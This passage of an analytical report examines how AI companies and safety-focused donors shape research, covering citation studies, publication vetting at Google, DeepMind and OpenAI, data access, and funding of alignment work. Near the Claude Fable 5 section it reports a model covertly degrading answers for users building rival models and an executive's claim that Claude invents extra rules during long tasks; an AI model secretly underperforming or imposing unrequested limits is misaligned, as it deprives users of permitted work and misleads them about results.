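But researchers can depend on companies without having a tie that these studies would count. In 2021, industry built 96% of the largest AI models, up from 11% in 2010, and its image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of those from universities. Academics who want to study the most capable systems need the cooperation of the companies that own them, no matter who pays their salaries. This supports Whittaker's argument that companies influence research more through their data and computers than through grants.

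The Brookings article discloses that the funders of FutureTech, the MIT project behind it, include Microsoft, IBM and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are the main donors to AI safety research. Yet the article argues for publicly funded computing power and better support for academics, so that universities can act as a counterweight to companies like Microsoft and IBM. One example proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that every paper with a tie to a funder favours that funder.

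None of these studies compares the conclusions of researchers with and without company ties, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Bosten and Kleinberg leave that comparison to future work. They cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry funding. They also suggest following researchers before and after they join a company. This would help separate influence from industrial selection, because a researcher who already agreed with the company would show no change.

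Such a study would be harder to do in AI than in nutrition. A paper that improves machine translation, for example, is neither for nor against Google. The study would have to compare papers on questions whose answers could hurt companies, such as whether a product discriminates or a proposed regulation is workable. People who did not know who wrote each paper would then have to judge which side it favoured.

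### Why company papers get more citations

In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those that named no funder. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) cites a similar finding, that AI papers involving private companies receive about twice as many citations as others.

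In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, funding type still explains less than 2% of the variance in citations. They report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the proportion of variance explained is the square of the correlation.

Their most striking comparison is also doubtful, and the medians are safer evidence. They state that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. They calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. As a group grows, its h-index usually grows more slowly than its number of papers, so this calculation tends to give small groups higher percentages, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest.

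The data also do not support the claim in the paper's full title that company-funded research is more insular. Papers in all three groups tended to cite others with the same kind of funding, but company-funded papers did so least by Gnewuch and Ruas's own measure.

Companies could have earned their lead in several ways. They release tools that other researchers use and cite, such as Meta's machine learning library PyTorch. They can afford experiments that universities cannot. They may also fund people who were already prolific. Some of their work is also very good. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for research that a company had conceived, carried out and paid for (Chesterman and Loy, 2026, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). However a company earns its citations, other researchers build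 on its work, and this gives it some power over what they study next.

### What company safety researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (AI that produces text or images). They used keywords and then an AI model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

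By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. The companies' work concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities. Even with topic taken into account, a company paper on generative AI had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. The data probably understate OpenAI's lead, because they omit about 13,000 citations to one of its best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions.

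Strauss and colleagues worry most about the shortage of research on AI that people are already using. They searched titles and abstracts for subjects such as medicine, misinformation and copyright, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table converts their counts into papers on each subject per 1,000 generative AI papers.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
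|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The universities published nearly three times as large a share on misinformation, but the companies published twice as large a share on accuracy. The shares on persuasion and similar behaviour were almost the same. These are small numbers, and the companies' misinformation figure is based on the equivalent of eight papers. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, although some of these discuss risks such as persuasion.

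Universities also focus on models before release. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to sort the papers on testing. The models classified only about 15% to 35% of them as dealing in any depth with systems in use, and the share was roughly the same for companies and universities. Companies differ more from universities in how little they publish on bias, misinformation and medicine.

### Commerce, fear or equipment

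Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence that its product misleads or discriminates may attract lawsuits and regulators. Alignment research carries less of that risk and often improves the product, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions and refuses to do harm. The companies' interest in accuracy fits this account, since invented facts drive customers away. Their silence on copyright also fits, since AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits at the time. But the universities, which had no such lawsuits to worry about, published almost nothing on copyright either.

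Sincere concern about catastrophe would produce much the same pattern. Anyone who fears that a model might deceive people or seek power will want to test for this before releasing it, because the damage might be irreversible. Strauss and colleagues accept that "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with existential risk, shaped research priorities alongside commerce, and they trace both alignment and testing to it. They think this preoccupation draws attention away from the harms that AI products cause now.

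Their categories cannot separate fear from profit as a motive, because "alignment" covers work on deception and power-seeking as well as work that makes a chatbot more helpful. Someone could test the two explanations by reading the companies' alignment papers and counting. Many should deal with dangers that no customer has complained about if the main motive is fear, while most should describe ways to improve a product if it is profit. Neither motive easily explains the scarcity of research on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because agents are both commercially valuable and central to fears of losing control. Research on agents may have grown since March 2025, when the data end.

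A third possibility is that companies study what they are best equipped to study. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies like OpenAI are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, while outsiders are well suited to conceptual and exploratory work. This explanation is plausible for alignment, but it doesn't account for why companies don't also lead research on misinformation and persuasion, since they have by far the best records of how people use their products.

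AI companies may do research that they don't publish. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind was slowing the release of research to protect its competitive position, and companies that review papers before publication can hold back awkward results. A count of published papers would miss research that is withheld or delayed. Concern for users' privacy could also discourage companies from publishing studies of real conversations, although Anthropic has developed a way of analysing them that is meant to preserve privacy.

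Equipment and sincere concern help explain why companies publish so much on alignment, but not why they publish so little on misinformation. The commercial explanation seems strongest there. Universities neglect deployed systems probably because companies rarely let outsiders see the records they would need to study them.

### Company money in a public fund

Companies also give money to public bodies, which then choose the researchers. The Grey Hoodie study mentions an early example, a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US National Science Foundation. Another is the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research created in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It started with £15 million, according to the UK government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*.

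In February 2026 OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's new total of over £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, along with charities and public agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia, but does not give the amount each contributed. The first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries, on subjects including game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients can also use computing power provided by the fund.

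OpenAI says its money only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support, and does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. This is believable for the first round, because the institute had designed the programme before OpenAI joined, and experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals. Applicants in later rounds will know who the backers are, and may avoid proposals that could embarrass them. The institute also has a reason to keep such a large donor happy.

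The UK AI Security Institute also names seven expert advisers who will guide the fund's "direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Most of the advisers are university professors, including Yoshua Bengio, and guiding a fund's direction is different from choosing its grants. But OpenAI's promise covers only its money, not what advisers with links to AI companies may do.

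Industrial selection is harder when a public body distributes a company's money, but the company can still favour a subject by choosing which fund to support. OpenAI chose an alignment fund, so its £5.6 million will pay for more alignment research however fairly the institute picks the projects. The public may need that research, and OpenAI presents its funding as support for ideas that might not fit its own plans.

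Grants like these will also make company money harder to count. A professor who wins one will probably thank the UK AI Security Institute in her papers, and anyone who uses Gnewuch and Ruas's method will record the whole grant as public funding.

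## How companies control publication, data and jobs

A company can influence research without giving grants. It can edit or block its own scientists' papers, refuse outsiders the data and models they need, and hire potential critics. Counts of grants and co-authors miss most of this influence. The evidence comes mainly from leaks and researchers who resigned, so it shows that such control happens but not how often.

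### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google already reviewed its scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 it began asking them to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters investigation published by Insurance Journal, reports that there were dozens of these subjects, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

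Reuters described three papers that changed under review. A senior manager told the authors of one, about recommendation systems like YouTube's, to "take great care to strike a positive tone" without hiding "the real challenges". Their draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and they removed all references to Google products. Another paper's authors softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

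The third paper showed that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers cut a discussion of how this might break copyright and European privacy law, and Google published the rest. The published version therefore didn't tell readers that Google's own researchers thought the flaw might be illegal. Company lawyers would probably want such a discussion cut whether or not the researchers were right, since a plaintiff could quote it in court.

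Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical-AI team with Timnit Gebru, said blocking papers for reasons unrelated to their scientific quality would be censorship. Google declined to comment on the investigation.

### The dispute over Gebru's paper

Gebru left Google that December after a dispute over a paper she had written with colleagues and with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft, in which the authors argued that large language models use a lot of energy, learn from more text than anyone can check for racism, divert effort from other research, and produce fluent text that easily deceives people. Google's search engine already used such a model.

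Gebru and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave conflicting accounts in emails reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that she told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, sent it to more than 30 researchers, and heard nothing of substance from the two teams in two months. She said her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who wrote them.

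Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared theirs a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the authors had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

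Both accounts of the timing could be true, because Gebru could have warned the policy team months ahead and still shared the finished paper late. Dean's scientific objection is less convincing. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it argued that these were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Google therefore seems to have held this paper to an unusual standard. Reuters could not establish whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" process.

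The paper came out in March 2021, so Google did not keep it from the public, though the dispute may have discouraged later papers. Bender had tenure and could speak freely, but she asked MIT Technology Review not to name her co-authors at Google because she feared repercussions.

### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

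Companies commonly protect trade secrets, and a six-month delay does the public little harm. But researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Customers choosing between models would want to know that. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as an attempt to make Google look good.

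Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI systems, had left DeepMind a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leaders, who he said did not share his belief that research on security flaws should be open by default. He chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so outsiders cannot check them. He also wrote that he seemed from the outside to be "publishing just fine", so his difficulties would not show up in publication counts either.

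### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left in recent months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises WIRED's reporting. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses, and preferred findings like its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

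OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading developer of AI, was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". He could have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it finds, or that it should be careful about announcing them. Nobody has produced a study that OpenAI withheld, so the accusation depends on testimony.

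Similar testimony appears in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety research. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Another former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who mostly commented on how papers would look rather than on their quality, and said that people avoid projects they don't expect to be allowed to publish. If so, the public also misses studies that were never started, which leaks can't reveal.

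### Publishing only the good news

A company can mislead readers by publishing only favourable results, even if every paper is accurate. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, note that Meta has published evidence that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote, and they accept that all of this may be true. Facebook employees also published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no Facebook paper on a similar attempt that failed.

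Suppose a company tries 20 measures that do nothing and tests each at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company publishes only that one, readers will mistake a chance result for a real effect.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that Meta's researchers have used looser standards for benefits than for harms. In a paper on well-being, the researchers counted results with p-values below 0.1, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect. In a later study with academics, people who left Facebook before the 2020 US election cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the many outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, too high to be significant at 5% but low enough to count under the looser standard. But this is weak evidence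 of bias, because the two papers appeared 14 years apart and correcting for many tests is good practice.

Leaked documents are stronger evidence. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children in its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. They gave the US Congress files to support these allegations. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such leaks point to much more hidden research. That is plausible, but people are most likely to leak the worst cases, so it is hard to estimate from leaks how much research companies hide.

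Their account of Gebru is one-sided. They write that Google fired her for refusing to retract "published work", but her paper was not yet published, and they leave out Google's claim that she resigned.

### Data that only the company has

Researchers outside a company depend on what it lets them see. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies gave them extensive data through APIs, which let one program request information from another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how the companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to track what spread on its platforms. X ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

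Access on the company's terms can also distort research. Companies typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed, so studies will understate how much harmful material there was. Academics who joined Meta's Social Science One programme waited almost two years for data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Nothing suggests that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics could not independently check the data.

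Only part of this applies to AI models. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and record its answers, so outsiders can test for bias or false claims without asking for data. Some companies also release models for anyone to download, and researchers can study those without permission. But only the company can see how millions of people use its chatbot and how their conversations develop. Outsiders who want to know whether chatbots worsen delusions or change votes therefore depend on the company for data, much as researchers who study Facebook do.

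An AI company can also change the product while people are studying it. (Organisations that test models for safety depend on its cooperation too.)

### Limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic did something like this in June 2026 with its new model, Claude Fable 5. When a user asked about a sensitive topic in biology or cybersecurity, the user saw a notice and a weaker model answered instead. But if the user seemed to be developing an advanced language model, Anthropic made Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user.

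Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's 319-page system card. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes a passage listing the company's methods, which included altering the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which change the model's internal activity. In its reasons for the policy, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic wrote that recent models could speed up their own development and that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service.

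Hidden limits waste customers' money and make research on the model unreliable. If Fable 5 does badly at a programming task, a researcher cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or Anthropic has weakened it. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, said the policy had met with "uniform disdain", according to Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. Anthropic apologised within two days of the release. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company kept the limits but promised to tell users when they applied.

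In the autumn of 2026, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said that Claude had ended his sessions and moved him to an older model. He had been using it to automate work on training data for another AI model. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026), a Russian article, reported his account, which is unconfirmed. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared.

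Later that November, an Anthropic executive denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. He attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, saying that during long tasks Claude may invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful (Infobae, *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic*, 2026). Both explanations could be right for different users, but outsiders have little way to tell which applies to whom.

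### The pull of company jobs

Companies can also hire the people who might otherwise study them independently. A typical computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Professors earn more than students, so the gap for them will be smaller.

Researchers also join companies for reasons other than money. When Carlini left DeepMind, he briefly considered a university post but chose Anthropic, mainly because he thought he could do the most good at a company that trains large models. He also preferred technical work to advising students. Other researchers work for companies part-time, as university economists do in OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme, where they lead their own projects. They may get access to data that their colleagues lack, but they also gain a reason to stay on good terms with the company.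 Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that researchers with such access will publish more and go on to become editors and reviewers. This would be a form of industrial selection, even if the researchers did nothing wrong.

Competition for staff can also protect the freedom to publish. The data company Zeki estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder told Nolan that this decline coincided with the stricter publication rules. Current and former employees gave other reasons too, including better pay elsewhere and low morale, so the rules were probably only part of the cause. Carlini moved to Anthropic, which he thought shared his views on publishing. Less famous researchers have less power to bargain, though, and he admitted that others might not get the assurances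 Anthropic had given him.

### Findings that companies published anyway

Some company papers do contain bad news. Google published the finding that AI systems can reproduce private data, but without the legal discussion. Dean said in 2020 that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limits on Fable 5 in its own system card, and the disclosure started the protests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate many office jobs. OpenAI's economists reportedly found it hard to publish on that subject.

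These examples show that companies do not suppress everything inconvenient, but some disclosures hurt a company more than others. A general flaw in language models embarrasses the whole industry, so reporting one hurts Google less than reporting that its model is worse than OpenAI's. Amodei's warnings may even help Anthropic by suggesting that its products are powerful. The best counter-example would be a study showing that a company's own product had harmed its users, published before a leak or lawsuit forced the company to discuss it.

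### Commerce or longtermism

The cases at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all fit ordinary commercial motives. Gebru and her colleagues criticised a technology that Google relied on, DeepMind wanted to keep its advantage over rivals, and research on job losses could make OpenAI unpopular. No documented case shows managers blocking work on present harms because it distracted from extinction, or sparing research on catastrophic risks. We would expect to see one or the other if longtermists had been responsible.

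People who work on the dangers of advanced AI have made the same complaints. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. eWeek reports that he complained it was hard to publish on every subject he cared about. OpenAI disbanded his team, and about half of the company's safety-focused staff had already left by that August, according to Fortune (2024). These departures do not suggest that OpenAI decided what to publish based on worries about extinction.

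The limits on Fable 5 come closest to a counter-example, because Anthropic cited the danger of AI speeding up its own development. Days before the release, it had published a report warning that this could increase the risk of humans losing control, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. But people can fear losing control of AI without being longtermists, and Anthropic was restricting a tool rather than censoring a finding. It also had a commercial reason to hinder its competitors. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will see slowing them down as a safety measure, so the safety and commercial motives lead to the same policy.

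The kinds of requests that Anthropic blocks could help show whether safety or competition better explains the blocking. Safety is the better explanation if Anthropic mostly stops work that would help AI systems improve themselves, but competition is the better one if it also stops customers from building ordinary chatbots. The examples in the system card, such as training infrastructure and chip design, fit both explanations.

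## How longtermist philanthropy shaped AI safety research

Longtermism is evident in philanthropy but hard to find in the companies' decisions about publication. The main donors to AI safety research want to reduce the risk of extreme harm from AI, and many belong to effective altruism or are close to it. They say so openly, so their motives are not in dispute. Critics still have to show that the donors' money changed what researchers studied or discouraged them from disagreeing with the donors.

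### The donors

AI safety research began with two small institutes and a few private donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI. MIRI changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that an AI far more capable than people might drive humanity extinct. The other was Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Only a minority of people at either institute had a background in technical AI research, but AI safety researchers still use terms the two promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, whether an AI system lets people correct it).

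The same circle helped to start the race to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, so he funded both early research on the danger of AGI and the first company whose stated mission was to build it.

Much larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and distributes mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 brings together its published grants and those of other donors. By that count, Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $82 million in 2021, then fell to about $46 million in 2023. The count for 2024 is about $28 million, although the organisation itself puts the figure at about $50 million. Some of its best-known grants were:

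| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | A new research centre |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | General support |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million over five years | A new policy institute |
| Redwood Research, a non-profit | 2021–2023 | $25.4 million | Technical safety research |
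| US National Science Foundation | 2023 | $5 million | A quarter of a joint research programme |

Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. The figure is probably so much higher than the yearly totals because this category covers more than technical research.

The next largest philanthropic donor in the genealogy is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $144 million from 2020 to 2025. The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, announced that it would give away about $160 million. The genealogy lists only $18.7 million in identifiable grants to AI safety before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and some recipients had to return the money.

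### From grant to research topic

A large grant does not always give the donor much say over research topics. The $30 million for OpenAI made up more than two thirds of Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in 2017, but it was general support, so OpenAI decided how to use it. At Berkeley, Open Philanthropy backed a centre founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. With this kind of grant, the donor chooses a director and a broad subject, and the director chooses the problems.

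Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research. The NSF issued the call for proposals, so it formally set the topics, and it normally relies on outside scientists to review proposals. A donor who wants to influence such a programme therefore has to do so earlier, while the partners are agreeing on its subject, and the published sums do not show who suggested it.

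If the NSF would not have run the programme without Open Philanthropy, each dollar the donor gave directed three public dollars to its preferred subject. If the NSF had already planned to spend $15 million on the subject, the donation only made the programme a third bigger. Transformer reports that federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research, which makes the first possibility more plausible but does not prove it.

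Donors have probably had more lasting influence through training. Of the grant money listed in the genealogy, $326 million, or 43%, went to "field-building", which includes fellowships, regranting funds and a large British government programme. Transformer reports that a tight circle of donors close to effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. One of these, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. By paying for such programmes, donors can help determine who supervises the next generation of researchers, which is how the effect of selection grows over time in Holman and Bruner's model.

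Personal connections also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" and has to be vetted, while someone he knows is much easier to take on. Hiring acquaintances saves time in a small field, but it favours people who already belong to the field's social circles and forums.

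Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do, shows how hard it is to trace a topic's popularity to a donor. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". But the genealogy finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, while the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers per dollar as the field's average.

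Hendrycks could still be right despite these figures, because the genealogy counts training programmes as field-building, even if many of their students go on to study interpretability, and leaves out the salaries of Anthropic's researchers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, described the incentives in a 2024 paper as students' need for advisors, funders' need for grant recipients, and free pizza.

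### A study of the field's culture

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the field recruits people and spreads its ideas. They began the study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was arriving. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had noticed a tightly connected group at AI events when she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and wanted to know what would happen when it became rich.

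In their qualitative study, Ahmed and her colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine how it sustains itself. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, lists the four channels they examined.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" describes four activities that sustain the AI safety community. The first is online community-building through career advice and web forums. The paper illustrates this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job at a technology company. The second is forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The third is research papers, which often circulate on the same forums. The fourth is prize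 competitions. Around 2022, for example, the forums advertised a $20,000 contest for arguments about AI safety, a $100,000 contest for imagined futures, and a prize from the FTX Future Fund concerning the fund's own views on AI.

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that these channels reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into one community. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas continue to reach people outside it, and losing one donor does not end its influence. When FTX failed, they considered how useful their study would be if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew.

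Ahmed also told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and do research. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. When once asked whether the community has a culture of disclosure, which is often required of industries that fund research, Ahmed said it had "a hard opposite", because she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise each other not to mention links to effective altruism. That is a fair complaint about openness. Because the professors were indifferent to the donor's ideas, they are less likely to have changed their conclusions to please him, though his money may still have given them more time for a subject he favoured.

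The study shows how ideas spread, but not that donors distorted them. By design, it does not examine other communities in depth, so it cannot show whether AI safety recruits, trains and rewards people in an unusual way, since many academic fields have summer schools, prizes and cliques. It also does not compare the conclusions of researchers with and without longtermist funding.

The way the study was reviewed also calls for some caution. It appeared in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. They told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were proving hard to publish, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too general about people, and he wanted a more "supportive" process. This may have allowed good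 work to be published that timid reviewers would have rejected. But it resembles what critics dislike about AI safety, where people who already agree on the main point assess one another's papers.

The study's critics have mostly questioned how much influence the community has. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024), published a month after the special issue, discusses a new AI plan from a bipartisan group of US senators, which drew headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on guarding against risks. Wang, by contrast, accepts the study's account and writes that the culture it describes drives much of today's research and policymaking. Within the community, one forum reader who responded to the abstract complained that they could not find the main point.

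### How far apart safety and ethics are

If donors built a separate field, its researchers should seldom write papers with people who study present harms. Roytburg and Miller tested this with the 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and ethics described earlier. They linked researchers who had written a paper together and dropped anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. As reported earlier, 83.1% of these links joined two people in the same camp, a measure called homophily.

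Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for each camp imply that about 47% of co-authorship links joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers, and 17% crossed between the camps. The separation was therefore large but well short of complete, since about 83% of links stayed within a camp, compared with the roughly 51% expected if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

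Some of this divide comes from the method. Each researcher's label depends on the keywords in their papers, so a joint paper affects both co-authors' labels and makes them more alike. A researcher who has written only about safety can never have a co-author who has written only about ethics, because the two would share at least one paper. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve people who have written about both subjects but whom the method assigned to one camp. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels at random to see whether chance could explain their result, but this does not remove the problem.

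They then looked for the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of researchers, about 46 people, appeared in 58% of those chains, and the best-connected 5% appeared in 88%. (The paper's abstract attributes a similar concentration to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.)

Few people bridge the two camps, mostly because a few people with many co-authors connect most of the others in any co-authorship network. When the labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% still appeared in 53% of the chains and the top 5% in 86%. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile because the top 1%'s share of the chains drops to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected people. It also drops to zero with random labels, presumably because the 100 include everyone in the top 1%.

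The share of researcher pairs within five steps of each other is a better sign of real distance between the camps. It was 16.9% for pairs with one person from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller have no data on grants, so they cannot show that donors caused the divide. But their recommendations name separate funding streams, conferences and university departments as things that sustain it. Different training could have much the same effect, since safety researchers tend to look for technical guarantees, while ethics researchers often draw on law and social science.

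### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

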